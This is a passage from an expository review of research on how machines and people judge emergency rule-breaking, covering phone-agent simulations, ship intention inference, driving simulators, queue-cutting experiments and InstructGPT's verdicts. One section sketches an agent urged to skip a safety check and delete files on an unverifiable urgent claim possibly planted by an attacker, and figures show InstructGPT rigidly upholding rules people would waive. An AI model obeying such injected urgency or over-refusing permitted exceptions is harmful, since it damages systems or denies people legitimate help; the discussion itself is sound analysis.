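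That tolerance depends on keeping the harm from making way small. A developer can let the car slow down, open a gap or pull over where there is room, but forbid it to enter a junction on red or mount an occupied pavement because a private car is sounding its horn. These limits also reduce what a bluffer can gain. However, the father will sometimes be stuck behind a driverless car that could have let him through by doing something riskier.

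None of this would let the driverless car in the two-car example refuse to give way in the hope that an oncoming driver will back down. If she crosses the line to get round a van, the car has to brake to protect its own passengers, whether or not it can tell why she did it. Refusing to yield would punish the passengers along with her, so any deterrent has to come afterwards.

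## Simulations and trials with software agents, ships and hospital robots

When a driver breaks a traffic rule in an emergency, the drivers around her have to react before she can explain why. A software agent could send its explanation as it breaks the rule. Researchers have mostly studied this in simulated societies, where an agent that breaks a norm gives its reasons and the agents it has disturbed decide whether to punish it.

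### Explaining a ringing phone

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated societies of 250 or 1,000 agents, each of which manages one person's phone. The owners move between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. One norm is to keep phones silent in meetings and another is to answer urgent calls, so when an urgent call comes during a meeting, the agent must break one of these norms.

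If the agent lets the phone ring, it tells the neighbours' agents who is calling and whether the call is urgent. Each neighbour's agent then works out whether it would have done the same in those circumstances. If so, it accepts the breach; otherwise it imposes a sanction, which represents a scowl. The caller's agent judges an unanswered call in the same way.

Ajmeri and colleagues compared these agents with two simpler kinds. One followed a fixed list of norms, chose at random when two conflicted, and punished every apparent breach. The other learned from the sanctions it received but never gave or heard an explanation. The researchers measured "social cohesion", the share of agents that regard others' actions as complying with the norms, and "social experience", the combined payoff to everyone a call affects.

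Cohesion was about 52% with fixed norms, 61–64% with sanctions alone and 82–83% with explanations. Experience in the same three conditions was about 0.55, 1.2 and 2.2. The results barely changed with the size of the society or the number of connections between its members. But when agents cared more about their neighbours than about themselves, they ignored calls that they should have answered, and experience fell below zero, although explanations still helped a little.

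The experience scores overstate how well the explaining agents did, because Ajmeri and colleagues calculated them differently. In the other two societies, a neighbour always loses 1 point when a phone rings in a meeting, but a neighbour who accepts an explanation gains 1 point instead. If the call is urgent and comes from the owner's family, the owner and the caller also gain 1 point each either way. With one neighbour, the total for such a call is therefore 1 point without an explanation and 3 points with an accepted one.

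People probably mind an interruption less when they know the reason for it, but the simulation is not evidence for this because it was built on that assumption. On the road, an explanation might make a delayed driver less angry, but it would not shorten the delay or make a crash less severe.

The neighbours also have an easier task than an agent responding in traffic, because nobody has to move aside for a ringing phone. They only have to judge the breach afterwards. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how to treat improvisers after the event than about whether to accommodate them.

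### When the exception becomes the rule

In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) had the phone agents learn explicit rules, such as "if the call is urgent, ring". Each agent starts with no rules, generates some at random, and keeps those that predict its rewards well. It also creates new rules by combining and altering the successful ones.

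An agent explains an action by citing the rules that favoured it. Suppose Alice's phone rings in a meeting, and her agent cites two rules: always ring for urgent calls, and always ring for family. Charlie's agent follows the first rule but not the second, so it weighs only the first against its own rule about silence in meetings, and punishes Alice's agent if the silence rule outweighs it.

The researchers again compared three kinds of agents, running each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps. The table gives cohesion, which here means the share of an agent's actions that those affected regard as complying with the norms.

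| Whose payoffs the agents count | Fixed norms | Learning without explanations | Learning with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's equally | 27% | 56% | 89% |
| Only their own | 27% | 49% | 68% |
| Only other people's | 27% | 70% | 77% |
| A mixture of the three | 27% | 58% | 78% |

Explanations helped in every society, but the norms that emerged are less reassuring. Where agents counted everyone's payoffs equally and did not explain themselves, they learned to ring for urgent calls, for people they knew, and at home or in the emergency room. Agents that exchanged explanations settled on the single norm of always ringing, even for a stranger's casual call in a library.

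The scoring helps explain how this can happen. With one neighbour in the library who expects silence, letting such a call ring scores −2 points in total and silencing it scores 2. If the neighbour has come to expect ringing, both score 0. So once enough agents expect phones to ring, the old norm loses its advantage. Agrawal and colleagues count the new norm as an improvement because it raises the average payoff.

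For emergencies, it looks more like a warning. If a norm is waived for every accepted excuse, it may stop protecting anybody, and a driver with a real emergency then gains nothing by citing the emergency. The standard for accepting explanations for crossing a solid line should therefore not fall as more people cross.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that a good explanation doesn't have to reveal everything. After 3,000 steps, their agents reached roughly 74% cohesion, about the same as those of Ajmeri and colleagues, while withholding about a fifth of the details that the earlier agents revealed. Similarly, the father driving to hospital would need to say that he has an urgent medical case on board, but not what is wrong with his daughter.

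### Learning norms by watching

Agents may also have to learn a society's norms without being told them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents built to do this by watching others. The learner assumes that everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. When another agent passes up an easy reward, the learner raises the probability of a norm against taking it. When an agent breaks a supposed norm, the learner lowers that norm's probability.

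The simulated orchard is beside a river, where pollution slows the growth of the apples. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which required a designated cleaner to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. The learner considered 68 possible norms and watched them for 300 steps, whereas learning by trial and error from sanctions can take millions of steps.

By the end, the learner had accepted 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were in force. Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, the river never became very dirty, so the learner concluded that moving about when the river was very dirty was forbidden.

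The learner also failed to learn a norm that was hard to obey. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to run after the cleaner to do so and often did not manage to pay in time. After 300 steps, the learner gave this obligation an average probability of only 0.4. It had often concluded that there was no obligation, although the farmer was trying to meet one and failing.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not test justified exceptions, but their method would probably misread those too. Suppose a learner assigns a 90% probability to a norm against crossing a solid line. It gives a driver in a given situation a 5% chance of crossing if the norm exists and a 50% chance if it does not. A driver then crosses to avoid a fallen ladder that the learner cannot see. This one sensible emergency manoeuvre lowers the probability of the norm from 0.9 to 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47.

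A developer could add a candidate norm with an exception, such as "do not cross unless something is blocking the lane". This works when the learner can see the ladder. Otherwise, before it revises its view of the norm, it has to consider that the driver may have had a reason to cross. It therefore needs the inference about reasons described earlier as well as the inference about norms.

Another of their experiments suggests that agents should not rely on observation to learn emergency duties. Six agents lived for a limited time, and novices replaced them one by one. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when each lived for 600. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that this was partly because their agents kept changing which norms they followed. But the obligations also applied only to certain agents at certain times, so novices rarely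 saw anyone fulfil them. Novices would also rarely see an agent make way in an emergency, so a developer would do better to program that duty.

### A siren and a solid line

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, November 2025) simulates a driverless car that must decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to lead to observations it prefers, while also taking into account how ambiguous those observations will be.

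The car starts in the left lane and can stay there or move right. If it crosses a solid line, other drivers honk, which it prefers to avoid. Normally its preference for the right lane is too weak to outweigh the honking, but in an emergency that preference becomes much stronger. The researchers call this a context-dependent preference, and it lets the car keep both the normal and the emergency rule and switch between them.

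The car cannot observe an emergency directly, so it has to infer one from the siren. It starts with a 12.5% probability that there is an emergency. It assumes an 87.5% chance of hearing a siren during an emergency and a 12.5% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, hearing a siren once raises the probability of an emergency to 50%, and hearing it again at the next step raises it to 87.5%, although the second update largely counts the same evidence twice.

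Constant and colleagues tested seven combinations of solid and dashed lines with and without a siren. The car stayed in its lane when the line was solid and there was no siren, crossed when the line was dashed, and crossed the solid line when it heard the siren, despite the honking. It was more certain of its choice after hearing the siren. The researchers suggest showing this certainty with a coloured light on the roof, which might help other drivers who cannot tell whether a driverless car is yielding to them.

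The simulation shows that a single set of preferences can produce both kinds of behaviour, and that the car can switch between them without a separate program for emergencies. It doesn't show how well such a car would do in traffic, because the right lane has no vehicles it could hit and the only penalty for crossing is the noise. Constant and colleagues also chose the preferences by hand to make the siren outweigh the honking, so the main result was close to guaranteed.

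The siren also makes the problem easier, because it belongs to a priority vehicle and has an agreed meaning. A father sounding his horn would be harder to model, because the horn could signal an emergency but is also the sound the car is trying to avoid.

### Reading another ship's intentions

Researchers have tested intention inference on real traffic at sea, where encounters last minutes and larger ships must broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The sea rules leave a lot to judgement, so two crews can disagree about what the rules require. When another ship appears to break a rule, an automated ship has to consider that the other crew may see the encounter differently.

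Sverre Rothmund and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology addressed this with a dynamic Bayesian network in *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022). A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. A dynamic network repeats part of the diagram at each time step, so evidence accumulates as the ships move.

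Some of the variables are intentions, which the network treats as fixed during an encounter. Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction*, list them in an extended version. They include:

- whether the other crew means to follow the sea rules when it manoeuvres;
- what kind of encounter it thinks this is, such as head-on, crossing or overtaking;
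- whether it behaves as if it had higher or lower priority;
- how much time it considers ample, and what distance it considers safe;
- whether the ship is acting in a way that the network does not model.

At each step, the software enters measurements such as the distance at which the ships will pass if neither changes course. It then assumes that the other ship's behaviour fits its crew's intentions, and calculates which intentions those could be. To predict the ship's next move, it generates possible paths and calculates how well each fits those intentions.

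Suppose a ship that should give way holds its course. Its crew may be ignoring the rules, but they may also think there is plenty of time, be content to pass close by, or believe they have priority. If the ship then turns to starboard, late but correctly, the network assigns more probability to the crew being one that acts late. The last item on the list matters most for emergencies. Like "something else" in the earlier table of reasons for crossing the line, it covers reasons not otherwise listed, and would include a ship swerving round a swimmer.

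Rule 17 lets the ship with priority act once it is apparent that the other is not giving way, but it gives no distances. This approach also partly solves that problem, because the network treats each crew's idea of ample time as unknown and so does not need one threshold for every ship. To find out what is normal, Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues measured how early ships in AIS records manoeuvre and how close they come to one another (*Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control*, 2023).

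They then ran the network on real encounters from those records. It inferred the ships' intentions correctly and distinguished between several kinds of rule-breaking: a ship that failed to give way, the wrong ship giving way, and a ship that gave way in the wrong direction. It was weakest at recognising when an encounter had begun. Mistiming the start can change how a turn is interpreted, because a turn that is ordinary navigation just before an encounter may be an attempt to give way a minute later.

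Mahipala and colleagues added two possible reasons for a ship's behaviour, shallow water and the next point on its route. A crew that should turn to starboard may hold its course because of rocks on that side. A network without a chart would classify this as a refusal to give way. With the chart, the network can explain the breach, and the other ship can predict that the crew will not turn to starboard. This is one of the few systems that check the surroundings for a reason behind a breach, although it can find only charted hazards.

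The extended network does not determine when an encounter begins, since Mahipala and colleagues assume that the software already has this information. They also assume that it has the other ship's next waypoint, which they consider reasonable in some cases because ships can exchange routes. But a ship that has just swerved to avoid something may have abandoned its route, so the waypoint would be least reliable in an emergency.

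Du, Goerlandt and colleagues (2020) take a simpler approach in *Improving stand-on ship's situational awareness by estimating the intention*. Their software detects when the ship that must give way starts to turn, then calculates which speeds and courses it can still reach. If none of them avoids a conflict, the ship with priority has to act, whatever the other crew intends. In simulated encounters, these estimates improved the situational awareness of the ship with priority.

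### Manoeuvring to find out

All these systems observe and wait, but a ship can also change course to make the other vessel's behaviour clearer, much as a driver might move slightly to the right to see whether an oncoming car reacts. In *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance*, Jeong, Chadda and Quattrini Li (2024) built this tactic into the planning software of a small automated boat.

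The software predicts only which side another vessel will pass on, by tracking the direction from the boat to that vessel. The way the direction swings shows whether the vessel will pass on the left or the right. If the direction stays constant as the vessel approaches, the two will collide. A neural network trained mainly on AIS records estimates the probability of each side from the last ten seconds of movement.

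The uncertainty about the side is the entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where the sum covers left and right. If each side has a probability of 0.5, H is 1 bit. If a turn would make one side 90% likely, H falls to about 0.47, so the turn is worth 0.53 bits of information. The boat chooses the heading and speed with the best combination of three things: information, distance from other vessels and progress towards its destination.

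Jeong and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations with 10, 20 or 30 other vessels in a square 200 m across. A run succeeded if the boat reached its goal without a collision or a near miss. The full system succeeded in 95.9% of runs. The rate was 93.6% without the neural network's record of past movement, and 92.6% without both that record and the information term. A standard method that treats each vessel separately succeeded in 66.8% of runs.

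Seeking information added about one percentage point, and remembering past movement added rather more. Most of the advantage over the standard method came from treating nearby vessels as a group. If only physical contact counts as failure, every method succeeded in more than 97% of runs.

The boat also may not learn anything about intentions. At least 80% of the simulated vessels kept a constant course and speed, whatever the boat did, so its early turn mostly determined on which side they would pass. That is still useful, and a clear early move also shows an attentive crew what to expect. But it would not reveal whether that crew was asleep, stubborn or dealing with an emergency.

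An early turn can also conflict with the sea rules. Jeong and colleagues want the boat to act even when it has priority, which they regard as good seamanship. But Rule 17 requires a vessel with priority to hold its course at first, and if the other crew is about to turn, a probing manoeuvre may create the confusion it was meant to remove. The simulations were not always safer when some of the other vessels also took evasive action. Jeong and colleagues suggest that these vessels were reacting to one another as well as to the boat, and got in each other's way.

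The researchers also tested a 2.5 m boat in the sea off Barbados, using virtual vessels for safety. Their system had no near misses, compared with 29 for the standard method, but 16 of those involved a virtual vessel that was not moving, so there was no intention to infer. Because the other vessels were virtual, the trial also could not show whether a probing turn would confuse anyone steering a real one.

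Finally, Jeong and colleagues replayed a 2015 collision off Cape Kodomari in Japan between a 12.6 m vessel and a 225 m ship. The ship had failed to give way as it should have, and the smaller vessel's crew had wrongly expected it to pass ahead of them. Their system predicted the passing side correctly and avoided the ship. When the researchers replaced its predictions with random ones, it passed a little closer but still avoided the ship, so keeping a safe distance was enough in this case.

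### Keeping clear in an emergency department

Hospital staff break the usual corridor rules when a patient is in danger. They run, leave equipment in doorways and expect everyone else to get out of the way. A delivery robot that keeps going because it has right of way, or stops in the middle of the corridor to let staff pass, could delay treatment.

In *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* (2021), Taylor, Matsumoto, Xiao and Riek designed a navigation system that estimates how urgently each patient needs care. The most seriously ill patients tend to have more staff around them and staff who move faster, so the system measures both from video and combines them into a score for each patient. It then learns routes by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for going near urgent care.

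The researchers used footage from documentaries about emergency departments and tested the system in a simulated one. It found safer and quicker routes than three classic navigation methods. This result is encouraging and shows that the robot can avoid high-scoring areas. But the score also defined what counted as urgent in the simulation, so the test could not establish whether those areas are where emergencies happen.

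Both cues can mislead. A teaching round can gather a crowd around a stable patient, while a patient who is quietly getting worse may have only one nurse at the bedside. Documentary makers also prefer dramatic cases, which probably makes the cues look more reliable than they are on an ordinary night.

Even so, this task suits a robot that cannot tell exactly what is going on. The robot should keep clear even when an emergency is fairly unlikely, because avoiding a teaching round by mistake delays its delivery by only a minute, while blocking a resuscitation team could kill a patient.

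The robot also has an advantage over a driverless car, because it moves slowly and can usually wait in a side corridor. But if the team has asked for the blood it is carrying, the robot has to go to the busiest bed in the department, so its navigation software needs data on who ordered the delivery.

### When the explanation may be false

The phone agents always told the truth. Ajmeri and colleagues left deception to future work, but mentioned the possibility of white lies, such as a man saying that his son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation. Selfish lies are a bigger problem, because if neighbours accept every urgent call, an inconsiderate agent does best by describing every call as urgent. The neighbours' agents check whether the explanation would justify the breach, but not whether it is true.

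The same question arises when vehicles send one another messages. Under American standards, an equipped car broadcasts its position and speed about ten times a second, and can add a warning when it brakes harder than about 0.4 g. European standards include warnings of emergency braking, an approaching emergency vehicle and a vehicle going the wrong way. These messages describe an event but indicate little about what the sender will do next. Newer standards for coordinating manoeuvres let a vehicle share its planned path and send others a request to make room.

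In the two-car example, such a message could tell the driverless car that the oncoming car was avoiding a pedestrian and would be back in its own lane within a second. The driverless car could then stay out of the way and look for the pedestrian. But a human driver has no time to compose the message, so her car would have to infer her plan from her steering and braking. If it guessed wrong, the driverless car would receive that guess stated with confidence.

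Digital signatures let the receiver check that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody altered it in transit. They do not show that the contents are true, since the sender may have a faulty sensor or an owner who has tampered with the software. A receiver can use its own radar to check a claim of hard braking, but it has no way to check a claim about a child hidden behind a van, which is the kind of message that would help it most.

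False messages can also do more damage than a false horn signal. An impatient driver who sounds his horn affects only the few cars around him, and other people can see him do it. A compromised transmitter could tell every equipped car within range to make way, without consequences for the person controlling it.

A sensible policy is to let an unverified message make the driverless car more careful, but not less. The car could slow down and leave a gap based only on a message, but it should not enter the opposite lane based only on a message that the lane is clear. Even the careful response needs limits, because braking hard after a false warning could cause a rear-end crash.

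At sea, there is the further problem that some vessels cannot share their intentions. In *Intent-aware collision avoidance for autonomous marine vehicles* (2017), an MIT master's thesis, Leavitt has automated vessels share their intentions so that they can depart from the strict sea rules when it is safe. According to Jeong and colleagues, this work assumes that all the vessels behave in the same way. In *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic*, Mahipala, Tran and colleagues instead let unmanned vessels collaborate directly and use a Bayesian network to predict how a human crew will respond, which they have tested in simulation. Any similar system for roads would also need to predict what some drivers will do, because cars that cannot send their intentions will be in use for decades.

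Software agents that work with text are even easier to deceive, because anybody can write "this is an emergency". Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers asks another agent to skip a safety check and delete a large set of files, because a full disk is about to bring down a hospital's booking system. The second agent cannot see the disk. The claim may be true, or the first agent may be confused or following instructions that an attacker inserted into something it read.

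Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives guidance on such cases. Claude should extend reasonable good faith to the agents it works with, but stay guarded and adjust to how they behave. It should be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority, and often treat them as a reason to report a concern. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that somebody approved the action, and check that report when the action could be harmful or irreversible.

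This is nearly the opposite of Spain's Article 70, which requires drivers to respond to the father's signals first and leaves any checking to the police. Both rules make sense where they apply, because making way for the father delays other drivers by a few seconds, whereas deleting files may be irreversible. A software agent can also often check the claim faster than a person can read it.

The danger in the constitution's approach is that some urgent requests are real, and an agent that treats urgency mainly as a sign of manipulation will sometimes let a system fail while it waits for confirmation. In the example, the second agent can reduce this risk by checking the disk's own records, pausing its less important jobs to free space, and alerting a person. These steps help if the emergency is real and do little harm if it is not. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave,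 so testing is needed to find out whether Claude takes such a middle course under pressure.

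## Experiments on how people judge and answer rule-breaking

When a stranger asks to go to the front of a queue because her flight is about to leave, the people waiting are in much the same position as the agent that could not see the full disk. They can rarely check her story, but they can decide whether it would justify skipping the queue if true. Most people do this easily, so queues are a convenient way to study how people judge exceptions. Reacting to rule-breaking while driving is much harder, and drivers in simulators often do it badly.

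### When people accept cutting in line

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people online whether someone could skip a queue at a deli, at airport security or for a single toilet. They recruited 407 participants and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant answered yes or no to the scenarios for one place. The 25 scenarios varied how long cutting would delay the others, how badly the person needed to cut, and whether she wanted what the others were queuing for. For instance, a customer who has dropped her spoon and wants a clean one is not competing with the people waiting to buy sandwiches.

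In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) combined these answers with those of 102 adults who judged children going to the front of a classroom snack queue, for a total of 403 participants and four places. In their examples, 88% of 86 people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveller skip the airport queue when her flight leaves in three hours.

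Approval varied by degrees across scenarios, so participants were not applying a flat ban. They also were not following the subtler rule that people may cut if they don't want the main service, since that rule would not excuse the diabetic, who does want it.

Awad and colleagues also had participants rate how much better or worse off the cut would leave the person cutting and the people at the front, middle and back of the queue. They asked, too, what would happen if everyone in her situation cut. The more harm participants expected, the less acceptable they found the cut, and their answers about everyone cutting were most strongly linked to their verdicts. Half of the participants gave the ratings first and half gave the verdicts first, and the order made no detectable difference.

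By contrast, the ratings of how much the cutter would gain had no clear effect on the verdicts, probably because the question worked badly. The ratings did not vary reliably with her reason for cutting, so participants apparently rated the diabetic's gain much like that of a customer who just wanted a sandwich. The result could also mean that participants applied the threshold for making way by weighing C, the loss to everyone else, and ignoring B, the cutter's gain, but that is hard to reconcile with the 88% approval for the diabetic.

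To predict individual verdicts, Awad and colleagues extended a "CP-net", a diagram of conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". In their version, the place and the reason for cutting in line influence a person's ratings, which then influence her verdict. This route represents slower deliberation. The place can also affect the verdict directly, which represents a quick rule such as "nobody cuts at airport security".

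The simpler of their two programs puts each rating into one of four bands, then looks up what most people with a rating in that band decided about the same place and reason. It does this for six ratings and predicts whichever answer, yes or no, comes up more often. It settles a tie by what most people said about that place. Both programs did slightly better than standard machine-learning methods at predicting answers that the researchers had held back from training.

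The program is more useful as a description of people than as a design for a responding agent. It needs a person's own ratings to predict her verdict, and an agent in traffic doesn't have them. It also looks up the reason in a fixed list, so it could not judge an excuse missing from that list.

### Would they agree, and what if everyone did it?

People can judge excuses they have never heard before. One explanation is that they imagine whether those affected would agree to the breach. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a deliberately odd story. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank between $100 and $1 million to do something to his neighbour's property, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. In one version, the stranger instead threatens to kill Hank's son. Each of 360 participants judged ten such acts, all under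 the same offer or all under the threat. Another 100 people said how much money somebody would want before agreeing to each kind of damage.

Participants found acts more acceptable when the offer was higher, and less acceptable when people would demand more compensation. This fits the idea that participants considered whether Hank and his neighbour could have struck a deal. Participants who only added up gains and losses would have shown a similar pattern, so the researchers also asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour afterwards. From this and further studies, they conclude that neither fixed rules nor total benefit can explain all the judgements.

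However, 59.7% of participants rejected all ten acts they saw, and offers of money rarely persuaded even half of them that an act was acceptable. By contrast, Jin and colleagues report that 87% of 60 people would let Hank paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save the son's life. People therefore seem much less strict about breaking a rule to prevent a death than for profit, although different participants judged the two kinds of case.

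Imagined agreement also gives sensible answers to some of the driving examples. The owner of a fence would presumably let a driver break it to avoid hitting a child, provided she pays for the repair. Drivers held up for a few seconds by the father would probably agree to let him pass, since they might need the same favour one day. Developers can work through these imagined negotiations in advance, since nobody can do so in 2.9 seconds.

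People also judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, take this to mean "if everyone felt free to do it", because many people would not want to do it. In one of their stories, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. The hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population collapses if more than seven do. If only two people want the hook, everyone can be free to use it. If ten want it, then by this reasoning it is wrong for even one person to start, although one person's hook would do no damage.

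The researchers express this as a formula:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + k)).

Here n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is the total benefit if they all did, and U(0) is the total if nobody did. τ determines how much the difference between these totals matters, and k is a general leaning towards "no". If τ is 1 and k is 0, the probability that a person finds the act acceptable is 0.12 when U(n) is 2 units lower than U(0), and 0.88 when it is 2 units higher.

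In one experiment, participants judged which explanations of why an act was wrong were convincing. For acts that do harm only when many people join in, participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses and "because that harmed someone" in 20%. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, children's judgements in such cases follow the same logic as adults'.

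The father's horn and hazard lights create a problem of this kind. In the earlier example, the signal stayed worth answering until about 400 drivers were bluffing. One late commuter who copies the father does almost no harm, but if 500 wanted to copy him and felt free to, the signal would no longer be worth answering. Drivers with a real emergency can all feel free to use it because there are so few of them.

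Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is less useful for the two-car example, because keeping to one side of the road is a convention. Levine and colleagues point out that nobody would explain why driving on the left is wrong in this way. The danger comes from one driver doing it alone, so an agent has to judge her by the actual consequences.

### Judging from movement alone

The participants in these studies read the reason for each breach, whereas a driverless car usually has to work from what it can see. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) came closer to the car's situation in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*. They showed 58 participants 21 videos of a game in which eight figures start in a queue for water, and one or more leave it to head straight for the water. Some maps have a single well, so the figures need a queue to share it fairly. Others have several wells, or a stream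 that everyone can reach at once.

The table gives the share of trials in which participants found it acceptable for a particular figure to leave the queue.

| Number leaving the queue | Fairness requires a queue | Fairness does not require a queue |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 89.1% |
| Three or four | 57.3% | 96.6% |
| All eight | 72% | 95.4% |

The delay the figures caused did not explain the difference between the maps. Participants had apparently worked out the queue's purpose from the layout, and they excused breaches that did not defeat it. A driverless car could in principle do the same with road markings. A solid centre line protects oncoming traffic, so crossing it to pass a stalled van when nobody is coming does not defeat its purpose. But the car would have to judge the scene without replaying it, whereas participants could replay each video as often as they liked.

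The results for maps where fairness requires a queue are less encouraging. Participants became more tolerant of leaving the queue as more figures left it, although on some maps the resulting crush delayed everyone. Something similar happened in Agrawal and colleagues' simulated society, where always letting the phone ring became the norm. An agent that took its standards from such judgements might become most lenient on roads where drivers already ignore the rules.

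### Language models on the same cases

Jin and colleagues used such stories to test whether language models could predict people's verdicts. Their 148 cases include 66 about queues, 54 about Hank, and 28 about an invented rule against "cannonballing" (jumping in with a big splash) at a summer camp's pool. One pool case involves a small emergency improvisation: a girl needs to get into the water quickly because a bee is attacking her. About 70% of participants would let her jump.

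The main model was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system. In one condition, it only gave a verdict. In the other, called MoralCoT, it first answered questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the breach would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose, then gave its verdict with those answers available. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a model's "yes" or "no" verdicts that are right with the share of true "yes" or "no" cases that it finds.

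| Method | F1 score | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.4 | 48.8% |
| Always upholding the rule | 46.0 | 60.8% |
| Delphi++, a model trained on moral judgements | 58.3 | 62.2% |
| InstructGPT, direct verdict | 53.9 | 64.4% |
| InstructGPT with the questions | 64.5 | 66.1% |

The questions hardly raised InstructGPT's share of correct verdicts, but they changed the mix of mistakes it made. Without the questions, 98.5% of its errors came from upholding a rule that most people would have let somebody break, compared with 67% with them. If it had been deciding whether to make way for another agent without the questions, nearly all its mistakes would have been failures to make way. When the researchers asked it to explain its direct verdicts, 79% of the explanations quoted the rule and left out the special circumstances.

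InstructGPT is far behind the models of 2026, so its dogmatism is not evidence that they are dogmatic too. Repeating the test on newer models would not settle whether they are, because Jin and colleagues published their cases in 2022 and the models may have learned them in training. A high score on new cases would show only that a model can predict what Americans recruited online think of a stated reason. In traffic, an agent has to work out the reason for itself, and a software agent may also be given a false one.

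People in a queue let a stranger through if they accept the excuse, but a driverless car must brake even for a drunk driver whom few people would excuse. Judgements about whether rule-breaking is excusable are therefore most useful when there is time to choose a response, as with the father, and when the police decide afterwards whom to penalise.

### An oncoming car in the simulator

In the Leeds simulator study by Johnson and colleagues, an oncoming car entered the participant's lane in one of three ways. Schumann and colleagues compared their model with 21 or 22 human runs of each version and described what most participants did.

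| Path of the oncoming car | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Cut across the lane at a sharp angle | Participants steered towards the opposite lane and avoided it |
| Came at a shallower angle, straight at the participant | Participants collided with it |
| Came only partly into the lane | Participants steered towards the shoulder and avoided it |

In each version, the oncoming car began to steer at the same time to collision, so the different results came from its path. Participants did well when the path left an obvious gap and badly when it did not.

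Participants took about the same time to brake in all three versions, but they steered latest when the car cut sharply across. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many avoided it mainly by braking, then made a final steering correction. This order is sensible because braking gives the driver more time to see where the other car is going. Judging by Riexinger's crash records, real drivers also seem to rely mainly on the brakes.

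The successful swerves into the opposite lane, which driving manuals forbid, are harder to interpret because the simulator moved the other car along a fixed path whatever the participant did. An alert driver might have returned to their own lane and hit the participant head-on, so the experiment favoured a swerve that could be dangerous on a real road. A developer who trained a driverless car to copy the participants who escaped could teach it the wrong response.

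The samples are also small. Because nobody can get hurt in a simulator, participants may react later than they would on a real road or be more willing to take risks. They also learn to expect hazards. In a Canadian simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues, 52 drivers each met three cars that failed to yield when turning into their lane. Schumann and colleagues used only the first encounter because response times and collision rates changed significantly in later ones. Most drivers who meet an oncoming car in their lane on a real road will have had no such practice.

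Recordings of everyday driving avoid some of these problems. Schumann and colleagues used two large collections, from the United States and Africa, which show that drivers brake harder as a conflict becomes more urgent. But these results come from cases where the car ahead brakes, and the driver behind knows which way that car is going.

### When the clock starts

The response times in the Leeds study seem long partly because the clock started before participants could know that the oncoming car would leave its lane. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that in real traffic it is often hard to say when the clock should start. A car drifting slowly towards the centre line may look normal for a second or more.

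Engström, a researcher at the driverless-car company Waymo, and colleagues proposed a solution in 2022. They measure response time from the moment a driver first receives surprising evidence of an event that requires a response. Evidence is surprising if it violates her expectations. A simple measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gave to what she then observes. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of one in 1,000 carries about 10 bits.

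The driver responds once enough surprising evidence has accumulated. Suppose she needs 6 units. If an oncoming car swerves sharply and produces 10 units per second, she changes her plan after 0.6 seconds. If it drifts gently and produces 3 units per second, she takes 2 seconds. This helps explain why people react faster in urgent situations. In studies of drivers following a car that brakes, the average response time rises roughly in line with the gap between the two cars.

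The model by Schumann and colleagues works this way, except that its surprise signal depends on how badly its current plan is likely to turn out. In one run, a car ahead brakes hard. The model takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move from one pedal to the other, for a total of 1.4 seconds. A driver who took that long in the two-car example would begin to brake with about 0.2 seconds to spare.

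An oncoming car is harder for the model because one change of plan is often not enough. In one run of the version that most participants failed, the model replanned four times in 1.4 seconds. Its first new plan was to brake sharply and edge towards the shoulder, because it still predicted that the other car would probably return to its own lane. The other car kept coming, and the two cars collided 0.4 seconds after the last change of plan.

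The model matches people's behaviour well, but this is only moderate evidence that it describes how people think. Schumann and colleagues adjusted its settings by hand to fit the braking and oncoming-car data. They kept the same settings for the Canadian junction, so those results are more persuasive. The model also failed to reproduce one pattern in the Leeds data, the difference in steering times between the three versions.

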